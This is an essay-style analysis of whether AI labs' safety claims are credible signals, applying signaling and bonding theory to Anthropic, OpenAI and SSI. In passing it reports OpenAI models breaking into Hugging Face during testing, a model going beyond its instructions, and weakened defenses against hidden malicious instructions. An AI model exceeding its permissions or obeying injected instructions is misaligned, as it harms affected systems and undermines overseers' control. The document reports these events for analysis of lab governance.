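Anthropic had a version of its AI model Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. CSET regarded the delay as a successful signal, because Anthropic had given up potential revenue to avoid encouraging a race. CSET thought OpenAI sent a weaker signal of its commitment to safety by publishing a system card, a document about risks and test results, with GPT-4.

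The delay partly passes the test. A company that cared mainly about growth had more to lose by letting a competitor win the customers and publicity. But a careless company might also have waited, because it lacked the computing power to serve the public, feared embarrassing mistakes, or wanted to hide its progress from rivals. It could also have kept training better models in the meantime, giving up sales without slowing its research.

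Suppose that six in ten careful labs would have waited, and that three in ten careless labs would have done the same. An outsider who began with even odds should then put the chance that Anthropic was careful at two thirds. These proportions are guesses, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would settle whether Anthropic was careful.

Anthropic's later conduct illustrates the problem of changing intentions. A critical post summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models that it described as frontier. If the critic is right, the people who relied on that impression learned something about Anthropic in 2022 that did not stay true.

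### OpenAI's pause

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", and had published figures on its models' perplexity "despite its competitive sensitivity".

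A pause in training is similar to the delay in the example of the two labs, so a careless lab should in principle lose more from it. But OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face breach, in the same month that it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Even a lab that didn't care about the public might have paused then, because a model that goes beyond its instructions is hard to sell, exposes the lab to lawsuits and can damage the lab's own systems.

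Outsiders also have to take OpenAI's word for the cost, for which it gave no figure. The company cited the cost as a reason for common standards, which would restrain its rivals too. Any lab that has already slowed down benefits if the others have to follow, whether or not it is careful. A pause would be better evidence if no accident preceded it and the lab had announced in advance the condition that triggered it.

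Outsiders would learn even less if SSI announced a pause, because it has no customers waiting for its next release. OpenAI's customers may at least notice when new models stop arriving.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity figures on November 22, along with his proposal for common limits. A lower figure means a model predicts text better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he put log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to resolve open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 percent.

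Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepted that the company had made a real sacrifice. But the size of that sacrifice depends on what competitors can do with the information, and they can do the same with a careless lab's figures. When a signal demands the same sacrifice from both types of lab, no amount of it separates them. A careless lab that thought it was ahead might even want to publish, since good figures attract recruits and investors.

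Publication could hurt a careless lab more than a careful one if it helped outsiders catch a lab crossing an agreed limit. At present it would not help much. OpenAI calculated the figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Microsoft's AI chief objected that labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki also set no first limit or date. He left open who would verify that developers had met the safety milestones, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted.

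Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7. OpenAI could have committed itself more firmly by promising that, whatever its rivals did, it would not go below 0.7 until outside experts agreed that it could monitor such a model. A lab that meant to race would have had much more to lose from that promise than a lab that meant to stop. The figures OpenAI did publish are useful for judging how fast AI is improving, but they are weak evidence of how careful the company is.

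### When AI does the writing

A thorough safety document used to be hard to fake because producing one took a lot of skilled work. AI has made that work easier. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models people of high and low ability who can prove themselves through either a written application, which AI can help them write, or a supervised work trial, which they must do without AI. AI saves everyone effort on the application, but it saves the less able more, so it narrows the difference in effort that made the application informative.

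Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that one unit of the signal is ten pages of convincing safety analysis, which costs a careful lab 1 and a careless lab 3. The careful lab then has to write just over 33 pages to separate itself, at a cost of 3.3. If AI cuts the costs per unit to 0.5 and 0.6, a careless lab will write up to 167 pages for the same gain of 10, so the careful lab has to write more than that, at a cost of 8.3. Although each page costs less, the careful lab's total cost is two and a half times as high. If readers give up before page 167, they can't use length to tell the two labs apart.

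In Vaccari's model, the able sometimes produce more to stand out, and sometimes everyone submits the same application. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, study workers who can buy AI output and pass it off as their own. Purchases by less able workers raise the standard, so the most able may have to work harder than they did before AI. But once AI is abundant and workers can also sell what they make, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they worked. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a study in which the link between cover letter quality and the chance of a callback fell by half after an AI writing tool arrived, and employers gave more weight to work histories instead.

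These models are about individual workers, but the reasoning probably applies more strongly to AI labs, which have some of the best writing tools in the world. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. That length is poor evidence of care, because a careless lab could have its own model draft as many pages.

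The test results in such a document can be better evidence if someone could contradict them. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, so they might have noticed a false claim about it. SSI, by contrast, could publish 244 pages about a model that nobody outside the company had used. In Vaccari's model, the able rely first on the supervised trial. The nearest equivalent for a lab is probably a test that outsiders run.

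AI does not make admitting bad news much less damaging to a lab, because most of the damage comes from how readers react. A long document can reduce that damage by making the bad news easy to miss. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes declines in safety that Anthropic reported quietly beneath a reassuring headline. For example, Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. The analysis also identifies comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A lab that puts its worst result on the first page suffers more from the admission than one that puts it on page 200, and gives readers better reason to believe it is careful.

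## Does refusing to sell products show that a lab is careful?

SSI has published no safety document of any length, so its refusal to sell anything is the most visible thing it does. Under its straight-shot strategy, the company plans to have no customers until it has built a safe superintelligence. This refusal looks expensive, and outsiders can check it more easily than a promise to keep safety "ahead", because a company could hardly hide paying customers for long.

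### Why it looks like care

Safe Superintelligence claims in *Superintelligence is within reach* that its business model insulates "safety, security, and progress" from short-term commercial pressures. Sutskever described those pressures in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that companies that sell AI have to join a "rat race", which exposes them to difficult trade-offs. A lab outside the market, he said, can concentrate on research and "come out only when we are ready, and not before".

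Some employees at labs with products share this worry. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, relaying an Axios report from November 2026, cites several who fear that executives will choose profit over safety when deciding on releases. If a worrying test result arrived a week before a launch, a company with customers would already have announced a date, briefed its sales staff and perhaps told investors what revenue to expect. SSI has done none of this for any product, so it could simply keep testing.

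SSI also turned down a faster way to make money. Sutskever told Patel that Meta offered to buy the company while it was raising funds at a $32 billion valuation, and that he refused. His cofounder Daniel Gross, then chief executive, left to join Meta and, Sutskever said, "in some sense said yes". People who mainly wanted to get rich soon would have had good reason to sell or leave, so those who stayed probably want something else, which may be to build superintelligence safely or to build it first.

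### A careless lab can be patient too

A signal separates careful labs from careless ones only if careless labs lose more by sending it (the single-crossing condition). Both types give up the same revenue when they refuse to sell products, but they get different benefits in return.

Any lab without customers saves resources, whether it is careful or careless. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that other companies use much of their computing power to run models for customers, and need salespeople, engineers and researchers for their products. He argued that SSI therefore has more computing power for research, relative to its rivals, than its funding suggests. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, about twice what SSI had raised in total at the time. Having no customers doesn't close that gap, but it does free resources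 for research.

A lab that sells nothing also keeps its rivals from learning what it has achieved. When Patel suggested that a release would show competitors how to copy a breakthrough, Sutskever answered that they wouldn't know how it worked but would know that "something different is possible, and that is information". A lab that hoped to win by surprise would want to withhold that information as long as possible.

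The table puts invented numbers on these effects for one year, leaving out whatever a lab gains from being believed.

| Effect of selling nothing | Careful lab | Careless lab that wants revenue soon | Careless lab that hopes to win by secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue given up | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Chips and staff freed for research | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Ideas kept from rivals | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Safety work without deadlines | +2 | 0 | 0 |
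| Total | −1 | −3 | −1 |

An impatient careless lab loses three times as much by refusing to sell as a careful lab does, so a refusal can help outsiders tell those two apart. It doesn't help them tell a careful lab from a secretive careless one, because both lose 1. An outsider who sees a lab refuse to sell can conclude that it is patient and has money, but should be cautious about concluding that it is careful.

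Even the first row of the table may give SSI too much credit. A lab gives up revenue only if it has something people would buy, and nobody outside SSI knows whether it does. Many other neolabs also have no product, and many of them probably aren't ready to release one.

Refusing to sell products has not obviously cost SSI any funding either. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has launched a platform for customizing AI models and raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Singh. SSI reached a valuation of $32 billion without a product to sell. Two companies are too few to show what investors generally prefer, but a lab can easily operate without customers while investors cover its expenses.

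Some careful labs will choose to sell. Patel raised their argument with Sutskever, saying that if companies release weaker systems one after another, the public can get used to them and prepare. He added that airplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. A lab that finds this convincing may consider years of seclusion more dangerous than selling.

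How much a refusal to sell reveals therefore depends on how many careful labs agree with SSI. Suppose 50 of 100 labs are careful, and 20 of the 50 careless ones refuse to sell because they prefer secrecy. If 30 careful labs also refuse, there is a 60 percent chance that a lab that sells nothing is careful. If 20 do, the chance is 50 percent, and the refusal is no evidence either way. If only 10 do, it falls to one third, and outsiders should trust the lab slightly less for having no product. Nobody knows the true proportions, so it seems sensible to treat SSI's refusal as roughly neutral evidence about whether it is careful.

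### Fewer temptations, or one large one

Refusing to sell products could still make SSI safer. A speed limiter makes a truck safer for other people on the road whoever is driving, even if the owner fitted it only to save fuel. Economists would call this an incentive effect, because it changes what someone does without revealing what they are like.

Suppose managers value three extra months of safety testing at 3. They release the system if customers are waiting and the delay would cost 5 in lost sales, but they wait if they have no customers and the delay costs only 1. They care about safety equally in both cases, but delay costs less when they have no customers. This lower cost is a better argument for the straight-shot strategy than the idea that the strategy reveals good intentions, and it is closer to what SSI itself claims.

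But customers are only one source of pressure. A lab without them can still fear that a rival will reach its goal first, and SSI has promised speed as well as safety. It also has investors, who will presumably want a return. SSI describes them as "aligned" with its goal, but Globes reported that some are believed to be pressing for signs of a product. SSI has not published the terms of their investment, so outsiders cannot tell how much pressure they could apply.

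Refusing to sell products may also give a lab one large temptation to ignore safety problems instead of many small ones. A company that sells ten products worth 5 each can cancel an unsafe one and lose a tenth of its business, while a company with a single product worth 50 would lose everything. The second company could spend three more months on testing, since no customers are waiting. But after years of work and with nothing else to sell, it would find it much harder to accept a result showing that its whole approach was unsafe.

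### Nvidia as a witness

Outsiders cannot inspect SSI's research, but Nvidia has seen some of it. When the two companies announced their partnership on July 27, 2026, Nvidia said it had invested "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". The investment is some evidence that SSI's research is promising, and it is stronger evidence than praise alone because Nvidia will lose money if it is wrong.

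The strength of that evidence depends on how much Nvidia actually risked. Nvidia makes the chips that SSI will use, and according to Globes, the investment would probably return to Nvidia through purchases of graphics processors. Suppose that Nvidia invests $5 billion, and SSI spends $4 billion of it on Nvidia systems that cost $2 billion to make. Nvidia's net outlay is then $3 billion, so it breaks even if its shares in SSI are worth $3 billion. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) notes that critics have raised this kind of circularity about Nvidia's investments in AI companies generally.

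The objection is weaker if chips are scarce, as eWeek reported they were. Nvidia could then have sold the same systems to someone else for 4, so it earned no extra profit by selling them to SSI and has the full 5 at risk. The actual amount at risk may be somewhere in between. Nvidia also expects SSI to help develop its computing platforms, a reason to invest that has little to do with what SSI might sell.

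None of this requires Nvidia to have judged SSI safe. The partners described SSI's research direction as a way to "unlock a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", which describes a goal. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported, citing Nvidia, that SSI had achieved significant research milestones. But in their joint announcement the companies mentioned no milestones, no safety tests and no conclusions about how SSI would handle a dangerous system. Sutskever said only that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up".

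Nvidia does have some reason to care whether a lab is safe. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, and that their legal liability would be "incredible", according to Tom's Hardware. A lab that a government has shut down is a poor investment. But an investor can lose no more than it put in, however much damage the lab does to everyone else. If an investor hopes to multiply its money by ten, and the system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that wipes out the investment, the expected multiple falls from 10 to 9.5, and most investors would still buy.

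Nvidia also could not judge the finished system, because whatever it examined came before the deal, which will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. A method that behaves well in small experiments may behave differently in a much larger model. That is an ordinary business risk for investors, but it is the public's main concern.

### How firm is the plan?

In the November 2025 interview, Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever said "Maybe" and that he saw merit in staying out of daily market competition. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because it would be valuable to have the best and most powerful AI "out there impacting the world".

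The first reason could realistically apply, because Sutskever also estimated that AI that could learn like a human and then surpass humans was 5 to 20 years away. Five years is a long time for investors to wait for revenue, and 20 would be very unusual.

His second reason, which has more to do with safety, is that people find it hard to imagine powerful AI from essays, so companies have to show it to them. He expected that once AI felt powerful, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety. He said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, and that this might affect SSI's plans. He thought even a straight-shot lab would release its superintelligence gradually.

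Sutskever deserves credit for saying this openly, since SSI's public statement expresses no such doubt. But it also means that nothing holds the company to its refusal. Going without revenue is what the previous section called an installment cost, and SSI can stop paying it at any time. A company usually loses something by breaking a commitment, but SSI would start earning money by breaking this one. As of July 2026, SSI had not formally changed course and still described itself as having "one goal and one product".

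### The model that was due in August

Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast in early August 2026 that the company planned to release its first model that month, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On August 26, Globes reported that he forecast a launch by early the following week.

Other hints were vaguer. 凤凰网 reported that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the company, but readers guessed that he meant Sutskever's model because Andreessen Horowitz has invested in SSI. Another commentator passed on what he called unverified rumors that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training.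 Globes reported that a researcher in Toronto had praised a model from an anonymous company, and that some experts believed SSI had already begun testing its model in secret.

Only Baker both named SSI and was likely to know its plans. He and Casado work for firms that gain if people get excited about SSI, although Casado may have been writing about a different company. August ended without a launch, and no release had been reported by early December.

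SSI may have postponed the model because it failed a safety test, or because it didn't work well enough. Baker may have misunderstood the schedule, or SSI may have given the model privately to a few people. If SSI did hold the model back for safety, giving up that revenue and publicity would be a far better signal than having no product at all. But SSI has given no explanation, so outsiders don't know whether it did this and can't give it credit.

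### What a release would reveal

If SSI released a model, outsiders could finally test something it had made. They would also learn roughly how much revenue the company had been giving up. Strong sales from the first day would suggest that SSI could have earned money earlier, but if the model was poor, refusing to sell had probably cost the company little.

If SSI released a product, outsiders still would not learn why it had refused to sell one before. A careful lab might release a modest model because it had come to share Sutskever's view that people need to see powerful AI, but a careless lab might release the same model because it no longer needed secrecy or its investors had lost patience. Good test results would show that SSI could build a well-behaved product, but a careless lab also wants its customers to have one.

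How SSI released a model would be more informative. Outsiders would have a way to catch it cutting corners if it had announced in advance which tests the model had to pass, then published the results, including any failures. A sudden launch with only a claim that the model was safe would give them just another promise. The company could also be keeping a stronger system for its own use, as labs with products sometimes do.

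Testing SSI's model might be harder than usual. Experts who spoke to Globes speculated that it updates its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while it reads new material. Some expected this to make it safer. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told the newspaper that there was no proof it would be safer and that constant learning might change the model in unexpected ways. If such a model kept learning from its users, it would differ within a week from the version tested at launch.

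### A refusal that others could enforce

SSI currently decides for itself when its system is "ready", and it can change what "ready" means. It could turn its refusal to sell products into a commitment by publishing a release condition. The condition would have to specify the tests, name an outside body to run them, define what counts as failure, and give someone outside the company the power to stop a release if the system failed.

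A condition like this could separate careful labs from careless ones. Suppose the tests cost any lab 1, and the system has an even chance of failing. A careful lab would hold back a failed system anyway, so the condition costs it only 1. A careless lab would have released the failed system and gained 20, so it also expects to lose 10, for a total cost of 11. If being believed is worth 10, as in the earlier example, the careful lab gains 9 overall and the careless lab loses 1.

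The result depends on enforcement. If the careless lab thinks it has an even chance of getting around the condition, perhaps by having its board rewrite it, its expected cost falls from 11 to 6. It would then gain 4 by making the same commitment as the careful lab, and outsiders would again be unable to tell the two apart.

For a product-free lab, the condition should also cover systems that are never released. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond certain levels of capability, starting with evidence that people can monitor the models. Such a rule would apply to SSI's training as well as its eventual product. SSI could adopt one without waiting for the rest of the industry, and its investors could have required one in exchange for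 funding, but Nvidia and SSI announced no such requirement in July.

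## What could a lab forfeit if it broke its word?

A release condition is only as strong as the penalty for breaking it. A lab could create that penalty by handing something valuable to an outsider and agreeing to lose it if a stated event occurs. Economists call this a bond, and a tenant's deposit is one example. The same deposit costs a careless tenant more than a careful one, because the careless tenant doesn't expect to get it back.

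### From police officers to hostages

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler described how a bond could keep police officers honest. An officer can gain by taking bribes, and his superiors will probably not catch him. Under their scheme, he joins by paying a fee that matches the temptation he will face. He earns interest on the fee as extra salary and gets the fee back as a pension if he retires with a clean record. If he is caught taking bribes, he loses the pension.

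Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied similar reasoning to company managers in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Investors expect a manager to waste some of their money, so they pay less for shares. The manager therefore gains by restricting himself, for example by accepting audits or limits on his powers. On this view, a lab should volunteer a bond whenever someone will reward it for being careful. SSI's investors seem to be paying for capability, so its reward would have to come mainly from regulators, recruits and rivals.

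In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Oliver Williamson compared a pledge that is forfeited if a promise is broken to the hostages that medieval rulers exchanged. Whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it, so the best hostage is one that the giver treasures and the holder doesn't want. A lab would therefore be foolish to leave $5 billion with a rival. It would do better to name a charity that receives any forfeited money but has no say in whether the lab forfeits it.

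### How large would the bond have to be?

Suppose that being trusted is worth *G* to a lab, and the bond is *B*. A careless lab that posts the bond and carries on as before will forfeit it with probability *q*, so it expects to lose *qB*. It will not post the bond if *qB* is greater than *G*. A careful lab could also forfeit the bond, through an honest mistake or an unfair ruling, with a smaller probability *w*. It will post the bond if *wB* is less than *G*. The bond therefore separates the two labs if

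*G*/*q* < *B* < *G*/*w*.

If being trusted is worth $2 billion to either lab, and the chance of forfeiture is 40 percent for the careless lab and 5 percent for the careful one, the bond has to be between $5 billion and $40 billion to deter the careless lab but not the careful one. These figures are invented, but they show how much the minimum bond depends on the chance of catching the careless lab. The table keeps the careful lab's chance of wrongful forfeiture at 5 percent.

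| Chance of catching the careless lab | Smallest workable bond | Careful lab's expected loss on that bond |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 20% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| 5% | $40 billion | $2 billion, its whole gain |

The smallest bond in the table would take more than 60 percent of the roughly $8 billion that SSI has raised. If outsiders had only a 10 percent chance of catching a careless lab, the bond would have to be two and a half times what SSI has raised. SSI could post that much only in shares, and at its 2025 valuation of $32 billion, those shares would amount to well over half the company. It would be easier to improve detection of violations than to fund a larger bond.

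A cash bond also costs the lab money even if the lab gets it back. Suppose the cash earns 4 percent a year while the lab's investors want 12 percent. Over five years, ignoring compounding, each dollar in the bond costs any lab 40 cents. A careful lab then expects to lose 45 cents per dollar and a careless one 80 cents, so the workable range falls to between $2.5 billion and about $4.4 billion. Even with the smallest of these bonds, the careful lab keeps less than half of its $2 billion gain. A lab therefore has good reason to post something it can keep using.

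As with delays, the range disappears if a careless lab has much more to gain from being trusted. If trust were worth $20 billion to it, the bond would have to exceed $50 billion, and the careful lab would refuse to post more than $40 billion. Patell and Guest, writing about governments, suggest increasing a deposit as the economy grows. They also consider depositing things that powerful AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. A lab has few of those, but it could deposit its own shares, which would become more valuable if it succeeded.

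A bond may protect the public even if a careless lab posts it. The lab might follow the rules while it has billions at stake. Outsiders would then be wrong about its intentions but still safer until it got the money back.

### Why not wait for the harm?

A catastrophe is the most obvious trigger for forfeiture but a poor one, because the penalty would come after the harm and the lab probably couldn't pay for the damage. Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it, because they ignore the part they would never have to pay.

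Suppose a lab with $8 billion could cause $100 billion of damage, and precautions costing $1 billion would cut the chance of this from 5 percent to 1 percent. The precautions would reduce the expected damage by $4 billion, which is four times their cost. But the lab can't lose more than $8 billion, so its own expected payment would fall by only $320 million, from $400 million to $80 million. It therefore won't take the precautions unless it cares about other people's losses, or an insurer covers the rest of the damage and insists on them.

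A bond that covered the harm would have to be $100 billion. If the lab instead forfeits the bond for an earlier breach, the bond only has to outweigh what the lab gains by being trusted, which in the example takes $5 billion. An early trigger also means someone is still able to collect the bond. Patell and Guest point out that a country with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. They suggest that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed a violation, which would at least force the country to attack two targets at once.

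### Events that outsiders could see sooner

A good trigger for the forfeit has to happen before the harm, be easy to verify, and be much more likely at a careless lab than at a careful one. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a careless lab can usually avoid a trigger that outsiders can easily check.

| Trigger | Who could see it | How a careless lab could avoid it | How a careful lab could set it off by mistake |
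|---|---|---|---|
| A missed inspection | Anyone who knows the date | Let the inspectors in but show them little | The inspectors cancel |
| Training above a declared level of computing power | The chip supplier or data center operator | Split the work between suppliers | An engineer miscounts |
| A changed corporate charter | Anyone who reads the public company register | Keep the charter and ignore its purpose | Lawyers make a harmless amendment |

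Another problem with limits on computing power, Brundage notes, is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a limit that is sensible this year may be too generous next year. The bond agreement would have to specify who could lower the limit, and a lab would be wise to insist that this person not be a competitor.

Several weak triggers together can be as effective as one strong one. Suppose the careless lab has a 20 percent chance of missing an inspection, a 15 percent chance of exceeding its computing limit, and a 10 percent chance of changing its charter. If these chances are independent, its chance of avoiding all three triggers is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 61 percent, so its chance of forfeiting the bond is about 39 percent. If the careful lab's chances are 2, 2 and 1 percent, its chance of forfeiting is about 5 percent. These are almost the figures that made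 a $5 billion bond workable, although no single trigger comes close to them.

### Bonds for mines and oil wells

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires American coal companies to post a bond before they start to dig. The bond should cover the regulator's cost of restoring the land if the company abandons the site. The regulator returns it in stages as the company refills the pit and replants, and keeps the last part until the vegetation has lasted at least five years, or ten in dry regions.

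Evidence from the oil and gas industry suggests that bonds can drive out careless firms and change how the others behave. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines a Texas rule that required producers to post bonds. About 6 percent of producers left the market immediately, and these were mostly small firms that were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Many of the smaller remaining firms cut production, and environmental outcomes improved sharply.

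Mining bonds have also failed. Regulators let some large coal companies "self-bond", which meant promising to pay without setting anything aside. Peabody, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with well over $1 billion of these promises outstanding. The companies replaced most of the promises with outside guarantees as they reorganized, but they might not have been able to. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding. A lab would be self-bonding in the same way if it promised to pay a penalty out of its future funds.

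The bond for the Summitville gold mine in Colorado was too small because regulators had set it to cover only ordinary restoration. The owner abandoned the mine in 1992 after it had leaked cyanide and acidic, metal-laden water. The state held less than $10 million, and the cleanup has cost well over $150 million.

An AI bond would need to avoid both mistakes, and its holder would have a harder job than a mine inspector, who can see whether grass is growing on a hillside and estimate the cost of planting more. Nobody can inspect a superintelligence that way to decide whether it is safe to return the money after five years without an incident.

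### What a lab could put at stake

The table shows how several possible commitments fare under the bond formula. Amounts are invented and in billions of dollars, and trust is again worth 2 to either lab. Unless otherwise noted, the careless lab has a 40 percent chance of incurring the penalty, and the careful lab has a 5 percent chance.

| Commitment | Careless lab's expected loss | Careful lab's expected loss | Separates them? |
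|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares worth 8, held in escrow | 3.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Damages of 3 for breaking a pause | 1.2 | 0.15 | No, too small |
| A neutral party can cut off computing power, at a cost of 10 | 4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| A rival can do the same, and would cut off either lab 40% of the time | 4 | 4 | No, the careful lab refuses |
| An independent board can block a project worth 10 | 4 | 0.5 | Yes |
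| The same board, if the founders can overrule it | 0 | 0 | No |
| Former staff may criticize the lab | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | No, but it helps to catch violations |
| A reward of 0.05 for exposing a violation | 0.02 | 0.0025 | No, but it helps to catch violations |

Founders who don't have spare cash can instead place shares in escrow with an independent third party. If the company becomes more valuable, they also lose more by cheating. But a failing lab's shares are worth little, so its founders might take a dangerous shortcut because they have little to lose. The agreement also has to specify what happens to forfeited shares. If the company cancels them, the other shareholders own a larger part of it and so gain from the founders' misconduct.

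Anthropic's founders have agreed not to sell their shares for up to 365 days after its stock market listing in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The agreement locks up the shares as an escrow would, but the founders keep them however they behave during that period. To make it a bond, they would have to specify what would make them forfeit the shares.

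Patell and Guest ask when a deposit should be returned. If the date is fixed, a careless party can wait until it has its money back and then do as it likes. They suggest returning the deposit long after AI reaches some level of capability, or using a deposit that never has to be returned. A country could keep its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host country could seize them if it broke its promise. A lab could do much the same by training in a data center that an independent operator controls, which would avoid most of the cost of tying up cash.

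Labs that agreed to pause could also agree on liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance that a lab would pay the others if it resumed early. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty meant to deter a breach. A court could therefore find that a lab broke its promise and still not make it pay the part of the sum that made the promise credible. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also raise antitrust problems.

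A veto over computing power stops a dangerous project instead of punishing it afterwards, but it is hard to choose who should hold it. Nvidia would lose sales and hurt its own investment in SSI by using a veto, so it might use one too rarely. Google also supplied SSI with chips and invested in it, according to The Decoder, but it develops rival AI models and might use a veto too readily. An independent body with a short list of permitted reasons for a veto would be better than either. It could enforce a veto only if it controlled the data center or could switch the chips off, since a supplier can't take back chips it has already delivered.

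Control rights can bind a lab only if the people they restrict can't cancel them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that elects four of the company's seven directors, while the founders together hold 50.1 percent of the ordinary vote. Public shareholders can't outvote the trust or the founders, which protects the company from investors who want it to hurry but does less to restrain the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

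An irrevocable right is also risky, because the people who hold it may change or turn out to be wrong. A careful lab might reasonably prefer to keep the power to correct them. It could allow changes to the right only after a public notice of, say, a year, so that anyone worried by a change would have time to act.

### Paying people to speak up

A careless lab can hide its conduct from inspectors more easily than from its own staff. Suppose that 50 people, about as many as Globes counted at SSI, know about a violation, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 percent. If only ten people know, the chance is about 10 percent. A secretive lab that divides its work into small teams could therefore raise the smallest workable bond from about $5 billion to about $20 billion.

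A reward for reporting can reverse this. If it raises each person's chance of reporting from 1 to 5 percent, ten people are enough to bring the chance of a report back to 40 percent. A $5 billion bond would then deter as strongly as a $20 billion bond without the reward, and the reward itself might be only $50 million.

The same offer costs a careless lab more than a careful one. The careless lab has violations that people could report, so it is more likely to pay the reward and lose the bond. To keep ten people quiet, it may have to offer each of them more than $50 million, or over half a billion dollars in total. A careful lab has no violations to hide, so it pays only if a false accusation succeeds.

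The reward also has to cover what a whistleblower loses. An employee with 0.1 percent of a company worth $32 billion has shares worth $32 million on paper. If a scandal halved the value of those shares, reporting it would cost the employee $16 million as well as their job. A reward of $1 million would persuade few people in that position.

Brundage proposes a worldwide system that pays people for exposing false claims about AI safety. One of his examples is a lab that deceives outside auditors about which model it is showing them. He cites as a precedent the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can give a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. He hopes such a program would seldom have to pay, because companies would expect their false claims to be exposed.

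Brundage also warns that rewards might tempt people to leak secrets, make up violations or cause real ones. In the bond example, if false reports raised the careful lab's chance of wrongful forfeiture from 5 to 10 percent, the largest bond it would post would fall from $40 billion to $20 billion. A lab could reduce the danger by letting an outside panel judge reports in private and by refusing rewards to anyone who caused the violation. It should also pay the rewards into escrow in advance, so that it can't decide later which whistleblowers deserve them.

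An even easier step is to stop silencing people. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released most former employees from it. Any lab could waive such clauses, and a careful lab would lose little by doing so. The waiver has to be permanent, because people will not speak if the lab can punish them later.

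A waiver doesn't protect someone the lab accuses of misusing confidential information. Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on those grounds. They rejected the accusation in an open letter and warned that other employees might now be afraid to raise concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. A lab that wanted its staff to speak up could state in advance which safety information they may share with a regulator or an outside expert.

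### Can investors sue over a false promise?

Securities law works a little like a compulsory bond, because companies that lie when they sell shares may have to compensate the buyers. The bond is larger for a listed company. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement about something important or left out a fact that the law required it to include. They don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them.

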